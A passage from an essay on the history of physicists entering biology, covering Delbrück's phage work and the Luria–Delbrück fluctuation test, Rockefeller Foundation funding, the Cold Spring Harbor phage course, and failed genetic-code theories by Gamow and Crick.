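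The assumption about where ionisations take effect was also a guess. Delbrück had expected that the rays would need to ionise one atom in ten or a hundred. When the result was one in a thousand, he inferred that an ionisation's energy stays concentrated for longer than he had thought as it spreads. If so, the figure of a thousand atoms measures how far an ionisation can reach and provides little information about the gene.

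Biologists later learned that X-rays also split water molecules, and that the fragments can damage genes the rays have missed. Timoféeff-Ressovsky had tested for indirect effects by bringing untreated chromosomes into irradiated eggs. He found a mutation rate of 0.16%, about the same as in untreated flies. This rules out a lasting poison, but not the water fragments, which disappear in a tiny fraction of a second. Cells also repair much of the damage, so many hits cause no mutation. A gene of a thousand base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder, has around 65,000 atoms, and many genes are longer. Lea and Catcheside (1945) were still working on the problem ten years later, in *The bearing of radiation experiments on the size of the gene*.

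The more general conclusion, that a gene behaves like a molecule and can mutate in a single step, held up much better. Perutz wrote of Delbrück's part that "its carefully worded predictions have stood the test of time", according to History of Information. Delbrück also gained a partner, Luria, through the paper. According to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies*, Luria was a newly qualified doctor, bored with medicine, when he read it in Rome while specialising in radiology and learning some physics.

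### Timing a virus

After Delbrück gave up on fly genetics at Caltech, he joined Emory Ellis, a cancer researcher there who had started to work on phage. Phages are too small to see under a light microscope but easy to count. A phage that lands on a plate covered with bacteria infects one, its offspring infect the neighbours, and by the next day there is a clear hole called a plaque. *The Growth of Bacteriophage* (Ellis and Delbrück, 1939) showed that the number of plaques is proportional to the concentration of phage.

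In an ordinary culture, some phages are attaching to bacteria while others are multiplying and others are escaping, so the total rises without showing how long any of these steps takes. The one-step growth experiment makes the infections start together and stops them after one round:

1. Mix phage with a larger number of bacteria for a few minutes, so that most of the phages attach.
2. Dilute the mixture heavily. When new phages come out, they now rarely meet another bacterium.
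3. Take a sample every few minutes, spread it on a plate of fresh bacteria, and count the plaques the next day.

An infected bacterium that reaches the plate before it bursts makes only one plaque, however many phages are inside it. The plaque count therefore stays level at first, climbs steeply as the bacteria burst, and then levels off. The time from infection to the start of the climb is the latent period, about half an hour at body temperature. The final plaque count divided by the initial count is the burst size, the average number of phages from one bacterium, which was about 60.

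An average of 60 could mean every bacterium releases about 60 phages, or that some release a few and others hundreds. To find out, Ellis and Delbrück divided a very dilute mixture among many tubes. If there are 0.2 infected bacteria per tube on average, the Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, predicts that 82% of tubes have none, 16% have one, and fewer than 2% have more. Almost every tube that produces phages therefore contains phages from a single bacterium. The number released per bacterium ranged from a few to about 200.

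Ellis had already done the basic experiment, the first one-step growth curve, before he met Delbrück. Delbrück's contribution was largely mathematical. Hayes's memoir, published by the National Academies Press, mentions formulas for how fast phages attach to bacteria and Poisson statistics to estimate what share of phages produce a plaque. The mathematics was simpler than what he had used in Berlin, but phage research badly needed it. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), T. F. Anderson, who later worked with Delbrück on phage, recalls this paper and two other early ones by Delbrück as a "little green island of logic" among conflicting reports.

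The experiment needed little besides bacteria, plates and an incubator, and teachers still use it. Augustana's *The "One Step Growth Curve"* sets it as a class exercise that begins with a culture grown overnight. Counting plaques showed that one phage went in and sixty came out, but not how the phage copied itself during the latent period, which was what Delbrück most wanted to know.

### Where does resistance come from?

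If you add phage to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the culture usually clears within hours as the bacteria die. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants remain resistant to that phage even after many generations without it. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück asked whether the phage had made these bacteria resistant or had only killed the others.

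Whether bacterial resistance arose by random mutation mattered beyond phage research. In a 2001 introduction to Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who thought bacteria had no genes in the usual sense. If resistance did arise by random mutation, bacterial heredity would look much more like that of flies and people, and geneticists could study it in an organism that divides every twenty minutes.

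The two hypotheses were:

- **Mutation.** At any time while the culture grows, each bacterium has a small chance of becoming resistant, whether or not there is any phage. Its descendants inherit the resistance.
- **Acquired immunity.** Each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving when phage attacks it. A survivor becomes immune and passes this on.

Luria could not identify resistant bacteria before adding phage, because adding phage was the only test for resistance. He tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as it should if resistance arose by mutation, but his results varied wildly from day to day. After months of this, he was watching a colleague play a slot machine at a faculty dance in February 1943 when he realised that the variation itself might answer the question. According to Robbins, Luria had results within 48 hours of setting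 up the experiment. Delbrück replied to Luria's letter with a postcard saying he was working out the mathematical theory.

The theory compares the mean number of resistant bacteria per culture, across a series of similar cultures, with the variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. If the acquired immunity hypothesis is true, each of N bacteria survives with a small probability p, independently of the others, so the mean is Np and the variance is Np(1 − p). Since p is far below one in a thousand, the variance is practically equal to the mean.

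If resistance arises by mutation, earlier mutants leave more resistant descendants. Let a be the chance that a bacterium mutates in one generation, and let N be the final number of bacteria. There were N/2^g bacteria g generations before the end, and on average aN/2^g of them mutated. Each mutant left 2^g resistant descendants. The factors of 2^g cancel, so every generation adds the same amount, aN, to the mean number of resistant bacteria.

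Earlier generations contribute more to the variance. The number of mutations in a generation follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean, aN/2^g. Each mutant leaves 2^g descendants, which multiplies the variance by the square of 2^g and makes the generation's contribution aN·2^g. A generation ten divisions before the end thus adds about a thousand times as much to the variance as the last one. Early mutations are rare but leave many descendants, so most cultures have few resistant bacteria or none, while an occasional one has an enormous number.

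Robbins gives an example with 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant. If we mix them and divide them at random into eight groups of eight, the mean number of resistant bacteria per group is 1.5, and the variance is usually close to the mean, between 1.25 and 1.75 in the four outcomes he lists. If we keep relatives together instead, the groups might have 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 resistant bacteria. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

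### The plate counts

Luria first had to show that his way of counting did not create large fluctuations. He took ten samples from one culture, spread each on a plate with phage, and counted 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20 and 13 resistant colonies. The mean is 16.7 and the variance is 16.4, about equal, as they should be for random samples from a single culture.

For the real test he grew twenty separate cultures, each from a small number of bacteria, to more than 500 million bacteria apiece. The counts were:

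1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35

The counts add up to 227, so the mean is 227/20 = 11.35. Their squares add up to 16,867, so the variance is 16,867/20 − 11.35² ≈ 715, or 63 times the mean. (The paper gives 694, after a correction for sampling.) Eleven of the twenty cultures gave empty plates, whereas acquired immunity with a mean of 11.35 predicts an empty plate about once in 85,000 cultures.

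We can also use the zeros to estimate how many mutations happened. We can't count mutations directly, because 64 resistant colonies may come from one early mutation or several later ones. But a culture with no resistant bacteria has had no mutation. If cultures average m mutations each, the Poisson distribution gives the share with none as p0 = e^(−m), so m = −ln p0.

For this calculation Luria had to plate the whole culture, since otherwise a few resistant bacteria might be left in the tube. In the series above he plated only 40% of each culture, but in another he plated all of it. In that series, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, so p0 = 0.333 and m = −ln 0.333 = 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture had about 240 million bacteria, so a given bacterium had roughly a three in a billion chance of mutating in one division cycle.

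The theory did not fit perfectly. Luria and Delbrück also estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria, and for the same 87 cultures the result was five times higher. The variance was also larger than they had predicted in nearly every series. Both discrepancies came from an excess of cultures with very large numbers of resistant bacteria, and Luria and Delbrück suggested that bacteria might mutate more often while growing fast. The extra variance does not support acquired immunity, which predicts far less variance than they observed.

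The test shows that resistance runs in families of bacteria that existed before the phage arrived, but not how the resistance works, and it covers only one phage and one strain of bacteria. Some bacteria do acquire immunity and pass it on, by storing pieces of a phage's DNA in their own, though this does not affect the explanation of Luria's plates. Explore Biology's *Mutations relentless drivers of evolution and disease* describes this system, called CRISPR, as an example of Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired traits.

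### Pictures of proteins

X-ray crystallographers came to biology with an instrument and a theory that already worked on minerals and metals. In 1934 Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot, later Dorothy Hodgkin, found that crystals of pepsin, a digestive enzyme, gave detailed X-ray pictures if they stayed wet, whereas dried crystals had given poor ones. The many sharp spots in the pictures meant that the atoms of a protein have a definite arrangement, which crystallographers could hope to work out.

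A photograph records only half of the information needed to calculate a molecule's structure. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves would give a picture of the molecule. The brightness of a spot shows the strength of its wave, but not its phase, which is the position of the wave's crests. A crystallographer can guess the structure of a molecule with a few dozen atoms and check it against the spots, but haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has about 9,000 atoms, too many to guess.

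Perutz, who had trained as a chemist, started on haemoglobin in Cambridge in 1937, with crystals from the physiologist Gilbert Adair. It took him until 1953 to show that he could attach mercury atoms to the molecule without disturbing the crystal, and work out the phases from the changes in the diffraction spots. In 1957 Kendrew, also a chemist, used the method to make a rough model of myoglobin, a smaller, related protein. Perutz got his first three-dimensional picture of haemoglobin in 1959, twenty-two years after he began.

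### What a good entry problem had

Comparing these cases suggests five features that helped, though not every case had all of them.

| Feature | X-rayed flies | One-step growth | Fluctuation test | Protein crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fast experiments | Partly: about a month and hundreds of cultures per dose | Yes: results the next day | Yes: results in two days | No: twenty-two years for haemoglobin |
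| A quantity to measure | Yes for mutation rate, no for gene size | Latent period and burst size | Variance and share of empty cultures | Brightness of spots, but not phase until 1953 |
| A use for existing skill | Radiation physics and quantum theory | Basic probability | Basic probability | X-ray physics |
| A link to a central question | What is a gene? | How does a virus multiply? (only a first step) | Do bacteria have genes? | What do proteins look like? |
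| A biologist as partner | Timoféeff-Ressovsky | Ellis | Luria, a doctor by training | Partly: physiologists supplied crystals |

A measurement has to bear on the question to be useful. The fluctuation test worked so well because the two hypotheses predicted very different variances, which let Luria and Delbrück tell them apart without an exact theory. Timoféeff-Ressovsky's counts were careful, but the estimate of gene size based on them depended on an assumption about how energy spreads that nobody could test at the time.

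Fast experiments matter a lot to a newcomer, who will have many bad ideas. Luria tried several experiments that didn't work before he thought of comparing cultures. He had time to do this because each took only days. Perutz spent sixteen years without a reliable way to find the phases. Protein crystallography succeeded anyway, so speed isn't essential, but without it a newcomer needs patience and a sponsor such as Bragg.

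The skills that proved useful were often more ordinary than the physicists might have expected. The phage experiments needed no quantum mechanics, and many statisticians could have done the calculations. Delbrück contributed the habit of asking exactly what each hypothesis predicted. Crystallography, however, required physics that a biologist could not easily have picked up.

The central question also left physicists some choice about what to work on. The one-step growth experiment measured only how long phages took to multiply and how many came out, but it gave other researchers a method for asking better questions. Even the fluctuation test was a detour for Delbrück. *Thinking About Science*, a biography cited in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck (1906–1981)*, says that his early work with Luria did not help with his main goal of understanding how phages copy themselves.

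Delbrück's partners contributed ideas and results as well as materials. Ellis had the phage and the first growth curve, and Luria thought of the fluctuation test. A footnote in the paper on that test credits Delbrück with the theory and Luria with the experiments. Without them, Delbrück might have been just as good at mathematics, but he would have had much less to apply it to. Gamow's later attempt to work out the genetic code by theory shows the risk of working without such partners, since he had no experiments of his own to check his ideas against.

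## Who paid for the physicists' moves, and what else did institutions provide?

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity built on oil money, supported Delbrück twice. He held his first fellowship in Copenhagen and Zurich from 1930 to 1932, according to *Max Delbrück*, a short biography from the American Institute of Physics. The Foundation was therefore paying him to do physics when he first heard Bohr talk about biology. His second fellowship took him to Caltech in 1937, and by then the Foundation had a programme for bringing physical science into biology.

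### Warren Weaver's programme

Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. His aim, as the foundation quotes it, was to get scientists to apply their tools, especially those of the physical sciences, "to the problems of living matter". Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) describes him as a conservative classical physicist who believed that quantum mechanics would not last. Weaver wanted biology to have better instruments and stricter experiments, whereas Delbrück hoped to find a paradox.

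In the 1920s two other Rockefeller boards had given about $28 million to the natural sciences, mostly to a few institutions for buildings and endowments. Less than 2% went directly to research. Their officers avoided picking individual scientists, partly because people might accuse a rich foundation of dictating the course of science. Weaver wanted to pick them, and the Depression helped him because the Foundation's income fell and it suspended large gifts to institutions. The trustees and the president also cut most of his original plan, which had included earth science and the structure of matter. He called the remaining programme "vital processes", later "experimental biology" and, from 1938, "molecular biology".

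Weaver mostly gave project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Each went to a person or small group with a definite plan, typically to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics and only six in genetics. Harold Urey and colleagues at Columbia University got money to use heavy water in biology, and Bohr and two colleagues got money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg was funded to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins large molecules fast enough to separate them.

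Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), estimated that the Foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959. That is slightly less than the two older boards had given to the natural sciences in the 1920s, but a far larger share of it paid for research.

### How the officers chose people

At first Weaver relied on outside committees to choose whom to support. As he learned more biology, he and his staff began looking for people themselves. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they used contacts from the Foundation's earlier work to find researchers who crossed disciplines, and persuaded them to take up biological questions. They judged projects on their fit with the programme as well as their scientific quality, and Kohler notes that Weaver could often discreetly influence a project's content. He largely passed over the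 older leaders of American biochemistry. Most of the people he funded under biochemistry were chemists, physiologists, physicists, mathematicians or biologists.

In 1934 the trustees reviewed the programme, and some of the experts they consulted disliked it. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, thought planned funding would tempt scientists to choose topics for the money. He also thought physical methods were general tools, not a programme, and found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should have so much power over biology. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, was more sympathetic but predicted that knowledge would accumulate slowly and might become very important in a few decades.

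Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, admitted that if a foundation announces an interest in a field such as astronomy, many institutions will become enthusiastic about it. He kept the programme anyway and told the officers to be more selective. Edsall's forecast was about right, since the discovery of the double helix came nineteen years later.

### Half a salary at Vanderbilt

Project grants suited scientists who already had a laboratory. Delbrück had none, so the Foundation supported him personally. It renewed his Caltech fellowship, and when that ran out during the war it advised him to take the physics job at Vanderbilt. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the Foundation then paid half his instructor's salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology. He did his part of the fluctuation test under this arrangement.

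Of the seven physicists in the table of movers who stayed in biology, only Delbrück clearly moved on Rockefeller Foundation money. Crick applied to the Medical Research Council, the University of Chicago employed Szilard, and Benzer was still in Purdue's physics department when he began learning about phage. If the Foundation brought many physicists into biology, it did so mainly through Delbrück, who recruited others.

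### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück's summer course was his main way of teaching newcomers. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) printed the full plan of the first course, which ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Students did experiments on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and discussed the results on the other three working days. Applicants had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers, but the listed prerequisites included no biology.

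In the first session students grew phage, counted plaques, selected resistant bacteria and isolated a new phage from faeces. Later they tested their resistant bacteria against several phages. They did a rough one-step growth experiment in the fifth session and a precise one in the seventh. In the ninth they infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and saw one kind exclude the other. Delbrück had thought this exclusion was a general rule, but he had just found that it did not hold for closely related phages and was working on the reason that summer. In nine half-days in the laboratory, a beginner went from growing phage to a current research problem. Several students stayed longer that summer to do small projects of their own.

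The course was small and cheap. Six people took it in 1945, and the laboratory collected $120 in summer tuition that year. Twelve took it in 1946, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1946) reported that they worked in pairs to save materials. The pairing worked well because several were excellent bacteriologists who could teach their partners. One of the twelve, Mark Adams of New York University, helped Delbrück teach the course in 1947 and taught it without him in 1948.

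Few of the students were physicists. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) counted 47 people who took the course in its first four years, 30 of them active researchers with doctorates. The enrolment lists include only five who were clearly physicists. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947) names three of them in one summer: Szilard, Philip Morrison of Cornell and Richard Roberts of the Carnegie Institution. The others were Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson, an Icelander on a Rockefeller fellowship, in 1945, and Benzer in 1948. Most of the rest were biochemists, bacteriologists or other biologists. Biologists also wanted to learn to count phage, though Stent may have been right that Delbrück aimed the course at physicists and chemists.

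Szilard, Roberts and Benzer went on to work in biology. Morrison and Sigurgeirsson found out in three weeks that they did not want to change field, and returned to physics.

The Cold Spring Harbor phage course ran for 26 summers and taught more than 400 people. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), at least 30 of the 130 or so students in the first ten years became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Some would have entered the field without the course, since people who spent three weeks of their summer on phage were already interested. The evidence that the course spread new methods is stronger. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits it and its successors with bringing new techniques to laboratories around the world, helped by published manuals.

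### Seven phages and one host

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked with phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory found a burst size of 60 and another found 200, either someone had made a mistake or the phages were different, and nobody could easily tell which. Small changes in conditions could also greatly affect the results. A. H. Doermann, Delbrück's associate, was studying phages that destroyed their bacteria within 25 minutes when few phages were present, but took almost eight hours when there were more.

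Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They called this informal agreement the phage treaty. Everyone who took the course learned on the same organisms, and researchers who ignored the treaty had trouble comparing their results with other people's.

Work from the summer of 1947 shows the benefit. Efraim Racker and Adams infected strain B with T2 and measured how much ultraviolet light the culture absorbed, which shows how much nucleic acid (DNA and the related RNA) it contains. Nucleic acid production stopped for five to ten minutes after infection, then continued at a constant rate. Seymour Cohen, who had been a student on the course with Adams the year before, had already found the constant rate by chemical analysis. Each result could confirm the other because both groups used the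 same phage and bacterium. In the same experiments, Racker and Adams confirmed Luria's finding that phages damaged by ultraviolet light can recover when several infect one bacterium.

A drawback of the treaty was that its seven phages all kill the bacteria they infect, while some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium and pass to its descendants. The American group largely neglected this dormancy, called lysogeny, and Delbrück doubted that it was real. André Lwoff, who began studying it in Paris around 1949, used a different bacterium. He knew the Americans well, having met them at Cold Spring Harbor's 1946 symposium. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $2,500 towards foreign scientists' travel to that meeting.

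### What a permanent post added

Weaver knew that grants and fellowships were not enough. In 1938 he wrote that able young physicists hesitated to go into biophysics because it did not offer "a reasonable chance for a permanent job". Changing that would have required new chairs, laboratories and systematic recruitment, which Kohler found the Foundation was unwilling to take on. Other institutions provided the posts after the war.

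Delbrück received Caltech's offer of a chair on 11 December 1946 and accepted it on 27 December. The physicist Patrick Blackett had tempted him with a chair of biophysics in Manchester, and Vanderbilt had promised him everything he wanted. George Beadle, the new head of biology at Caltech, made Delbrück his first faculty appointment. Rockefeller had funded Beadle's own research on how genes work, and Caltech was one of the main beneficiaries of Weaver's programme, so the programme had helped build the department that hired Delbrück.

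The Caltech chair let Delbrück train other people. A scientist on a fellowship can do good experiments but can't promise anyone a place to work in three years' time. At Vanderbilt, Delbrück had no biology students and recruited only Doermann in seven years. At Caltech, he soon had visitors from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, the University of Copenhagen and Schrödinger's institute in Dublin.

In Britain the Medical Research Council, a government body, set up two units in 1947, one of them for Perutz and Kendrew at the Cavendish, the physics laboratory in Cambridge. Perutz had lived on a Rockefeller grant from 1939 and then on a chemical company's fellowship. When the fellowship was about to end, Bragg, who headed the Cavendish, persuaded the Council's secretary to take over the funding. The unit gave Perutz time. On three-year grants, he would have needed seven renewals between his first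 work on haemoglobin and his first picture of it, with little to show a reviewer for most of those years. The unit could also take in people whom a university department might have refused, such as Crick, who joined in 1949 without a doctorate.

The other unit was for Randall at King's College London. It put physicists, chemists and biologists in one department, with a workshop to build their instruments. Wilkins moved there with Randall, and the unit's X-ray photographs of DNA became essential evidence for the double helix. A project grant could have paid for the camera but would not have kept the specialists together while they worked out what to photograph.

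### Did the Rockefeller money matter?

A forum post recommending *A report on scientific branch creation* says that Weaver "basically created the field of molecular biology", which is a stronger claim than historians usually make. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes the common view that he helped set the stage by funding physicists, chemists and mathematicians who were willing to work on biology. Kay went further than most historians. According to the summary on AbeBooks, she argued that leading scientists and their foundations deliberately steered biology towards their own vision of science and society.

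In 1982 Abir-Am challenged the standard view of the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), she argued that the Foundation paid to transfer techniques from physics and chemistry to biology, which she called "colonisation", and that this favoured people who had an instrument to apply over people with better biological ideas. She also argued that the Foundation's funding can't explain how molecular biology became a discipline, because that happened in the 1960s, long after governments had replaced foundations as the main source of money. She concluded that the Foundation sped up the use of molecular methods, but that its contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real.

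Four historians replied to Abir-Am. Yoxen argued that the Foundation's money changed what biologists would accept as an explanation, because once funders and scientists had described a problem in terms of molecules, only a molecular answer was acceptable. John Fuerst likewise thought that physics had supplied problems as well as techniques. Abir-Am answered that they were confusing the philosophy of the Foundation's officers with what the officers actually funded. Kohler later argued instead that Weaver cared less about particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines.

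Abir-Am is right that Weaver favoured techniques. He let experimental embryology stay small because he thought it was not yet ready for X-ray and chemical analysis. In 1936 he admitted that much of the funding had produced more research without changing its nature. He listed the work of the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch among the best evidence of a deeper influence, but her theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong. Avery's group discovered that DNA carries heredity while working at the Rockefeller Institute, which Flexner had built on the opposite principle of leaving good scientists alone.

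But techniques can matter as much as ideas. Meselson and Stahl used a heavy isotope of nitrogen and an ultracentrifuge to show in 1958 how DNA copies itself. Weaver had paid to bring isotopes and ultracentrifuges into biology more than twenty years earlier, before anybody could have designed that experiment. Delbrück doesn't fit Abir-Am's account either, because he brought no instrument from physics. The Foundation backed him as a person, which is closer to Kohler's description.

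Kay's claim that foundations steered biology on purpose needs qualifying, because the Foundation adopted Weaver's plan partly by luck. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had wanted to concentrate on the science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in 1931 after less than a year. If Spoehr had stayed, the physicists would probably have had to look elsewhere for money.

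### Physics as a source of authority

Keller, in *Physics and the Emergence of Molecular Biology* (1990), argued that physics also gave biologists authority. After quantum mechanics and the bomb, physicists had more prestige than any other scientists. Biologists who adopted physicists' language and taste for simple systems, and could mention famous physicists as allies, could more easily get people to take their work seriously. On this view a physicist could help biology, as Schrödinger did, without solving any biological problem.

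Some evidence supports Keller's view, although authority is hard to separate from ability because the same people often had both. The National Academy of Sciences attributes the 1946 job offers partly to Delbrück's background as a theoretical physicist, although he had done nothing remarkable in physics. Perutz, a chemist with no results yet on haemoglobin, got his unit because a Nobel Prize-winning physicist asked for it. Authority could also cause resentment, as Flexner's complaint about physicists shows, and it would not have kept phage research going if the experiments had failed.

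### What each kind of help did for the newcomers

The newcomers needed different things. Crick needed an income first, and a studentship was enough to get him started. Benzer and Szilard already had salaries but needed to learn how to handle phage, which the course taught them.

The standard phages helped beginners most. Szilard and Novick crossed T2 with T4 in the summer they took the course. They couldn't settle their question, but the experienced people around them knew the same phages and could judge their work. If they had used a phage of their own, they would have spent months describing it before anyone could say whether their results were interesting.

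Permanent posts mattered more for keeping physicists in biology than for getting them started, and they were nearly essential for problems that took many years, such as the structure of haemoglobin. They also gave later arrivals somewhere to go. Weigle, for example, went to Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech.

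## Which of the physicists' ventures in biology failed?

Some of the physicists' best-known ideas about biology were wrong, even when the people behind them had money, posts and talent. Delbrück never found the new kind of law he hoped for in heredity. Gamow and Crick each proposed elegant genetic codes that cells do not use. Nicolas Rashevsky, another Rockefeller grantee, spent thirty years at the University of Chicago on mathematical models that few biologists ever used. After 1945, American biophysics had plenty of money but too few good problems to spend it on.

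### The missing paradox

Delbrück was looking for a biological equivalent of the hydrogen atom, whose stability nobody could explain without quantum mechanics. Under classical physics, its electron should lose energy and fall into the proton. In his 1978 Caltech interview, Delbrück said that Bohr's ideas about biology had made no sense to him until Bohr used this comparison. By analogy, a chemist might analyse every compound in a bacterium and still be unable to explain why it was alive without an equally new point of view.

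This hope also explains Delbrück's impatience with biochemistry. Biochemists were tracing how cells turn one small molecule into another, and he thought they could do this forever without learning how a gene copies itself. He expected the answer to be simple and strange, and phage was the simplest thing he knew of that reproduced.

The answer was simple but not strange. Each strand of DNA is a sequence of four bases, A, T, G and C. A pairs only with T, and G only with C, so either strand specifies the other. If the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner. The shapes of the molecules and the weak bonds between them explain the copying, so no new principle is needed. Delbrück quickly accepted this and told Bohr that the discovery equalled Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus.

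He still saw a difficulty, because the strands wind around each other and the cell has to untwist them to copy them. In 1954 he proposed that they break and rejoin during copying, which would scatter pieces of the old strands through both new molecules. Meselson and Stahl's experiment ruled out this scattering four years later. Biochemists later found enzymes that untangle DNA by cutting and rejoining it, though not in the way he had suggested.

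Delbrück kept looking for a simple law elsewhere. In 1940 a microbiologist had told him that certain bacteria could detect a 10% difference in brightness, whether the light was dim or a billion times brighter. A mechanism that worked over such a range would have to be very general. But when his first graduate student at Caltech tested the bacteria, the range was only about a hundredfold. Delbrück moved on to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, and in 1978 he still did not know how it sensed small differences over a wide range.

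By 1949 he had seen why this kind of search is risky. Evolution can produce a simple regularity by combining complicated mechanisms. For example, people see well in both dim and bright light partly because their pupils open and close, and partly because the retina and nerves adjust separately. A physicist who finds a simple law in an organism therefore can't assume that the law has a simple cause.

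### Gamow's diamonds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. When Gamow read about the double helix in 1953, he asked how DNA's four bases could specify all twenty. One base can specify only four amino acids, and a pair only sixteen. A triplet can specify 64, which is 44 more than needed, and Gamow wanted to explain why there were only twenty.

Gamow imagined that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped holes along the double helix. Each hole has one base at the top, one at the bottom, and a pair of bases across the middle. He assumed that flipping a diamond over would not change which amino acid fitted. The top and bottom bases can form ten combinations, because their order doesn't matter, and the middle pair is either A with T or G with C. That makes twenty kinds of hole, one for each amino acid used in proteins. Brenner, a South African biologist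 who worked on the code with Crick, recalled that people thought "the magic number had been reached".

Neighbouring diamonds share corners, so the triplets overlap. A cell would read the sequence ABCDE as ABC, BCD and CDE. This restricts the order of amino acids in a protein, since only four triplets can follow ABC, all of them starting with BC. In 1957 Brenner used this restriction to test every code in which neighbouring triplets share two bases:

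1. A triplet can have at most four different triplets after it, and at most four before it.
2. An amino acid with nine different neighbours on one side must therefore have at least three triplets of its own.
3. Work out this minimum for each amino acid from known protein sequences, and add up the results.

The total was more than 64, so no code of this kind was possible. Brenner could show this without knowing which triplet stood for which amino acid, but he needed protein sequences that biochemists had spent years working out.

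Gamow's attempt still helped. Crick recalled, in an article reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, that it made him and Watson decide which amino acids belonged on the standard list. Delbrück, like everybody else, had rejected Gamow's diamond scheme, but he later admitted that Gamow had been right that the genetic code follows simple rules, which Delbrück had not been prepared to believe.

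### A code without commas

If triplets don't overlap, the cell needs a way to find where each one starts, because DNA has no "commas" to separate them. Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, considered two solutions. The cell could start at one end and count in threes. Or only some triplets might "make sense", chosen so that a cell that started in the wrong place would read only nonsense. They had no evidence about the first solution, so they worked on the second.

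They asked how many triplets could make sense under this rule. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

1. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets.
2. Four of them repeat one letter, such as AAA. Two of these in a row give AAAAAA, which still reads AAA if you start one letter late. All four must be nonsense, which leaves 60.
3. The other 60 form groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two ABCs in a row give ABCABC, which contains both BCA and CAB out of step. Only one triplet in each group can make sense.
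4. The maximum is therefore 60 / 3 = 20.

A code can reach this maximum. In one that does, the four letters are numbered from 1 to 4, and a triplet makes sense only if its middle letter is higher than the first and at least as high as the third. Two such triplets have 2 in the middle, six have 3, and twelve have 4, for a total of twenty. If you start reading one letter late, every triplet breaks the rule because its middle letter is not higher than its first. If you start two letters late, every triplet breaks it because its third letter is higher than its middle one.

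This is a beautiful result, but getting twenty was weak evidence. Gamow had also got twenty, from quite different assumptions, and theorists had little reason to circulate schemes that gave another number. Crick and his colleagues knew they were speculating. They made forty copies of the note for the RNA Tie Club, Gamow's informal group of people interested in the code, and opened it with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument. They ended it by remarking that "in any case it makes a nice problem". When they published the idea in 1957, they called their assumptions too precarious to inspire much confidence.

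In 1961 Nirenberg and Matthaei, working at the US National Institutes of Health, refuted the comma-free code. They broke open bacteria and prepared an extract that could still make protein. Then they added artificial RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to where the cell makes proteins. RNA uses the base U where DNA has T, and theirs contained only U. Using radioactively labelled amino acids, they found that the extract joined molecules of the amino acid phenylalanine into a chain. UUU therefore stands for phenylalanine, but in a comma-free code it can't stand for any amino acid.

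Later that year Crick, Brenner and two colleagues showed with phage that adding or removing a single base ruins a gene, while three additions close together can leave it working. This meant the cell reads bases three at a time from a fixed starting point, the solution the 1956 note had set aside. By 1966 biochemists had deciphered the whole code. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein.

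The number twenty had no arithmetical explanation. Brian Hayes's *Ode to the Code* discusses the theory that the code is a "frozen accident", arbitrary at first and then too disruptive to change. Hayes notes that some organisms use slightly different codes, so natural selection may have improved the code. Either way, nobody could have deduced its history from the number of letters.

The science writer Carl Zimmer credits Gamow's wrong answer with prompting other researchers to crack the code. That is true of Crick and Brenner, but Nirenberg, a biochemist outside Gamow's club, cracked it by learning how to make protein in a test tube. Solomon Golomb and others went on to develop the comma-free code as mathematics, for its own sake.

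### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

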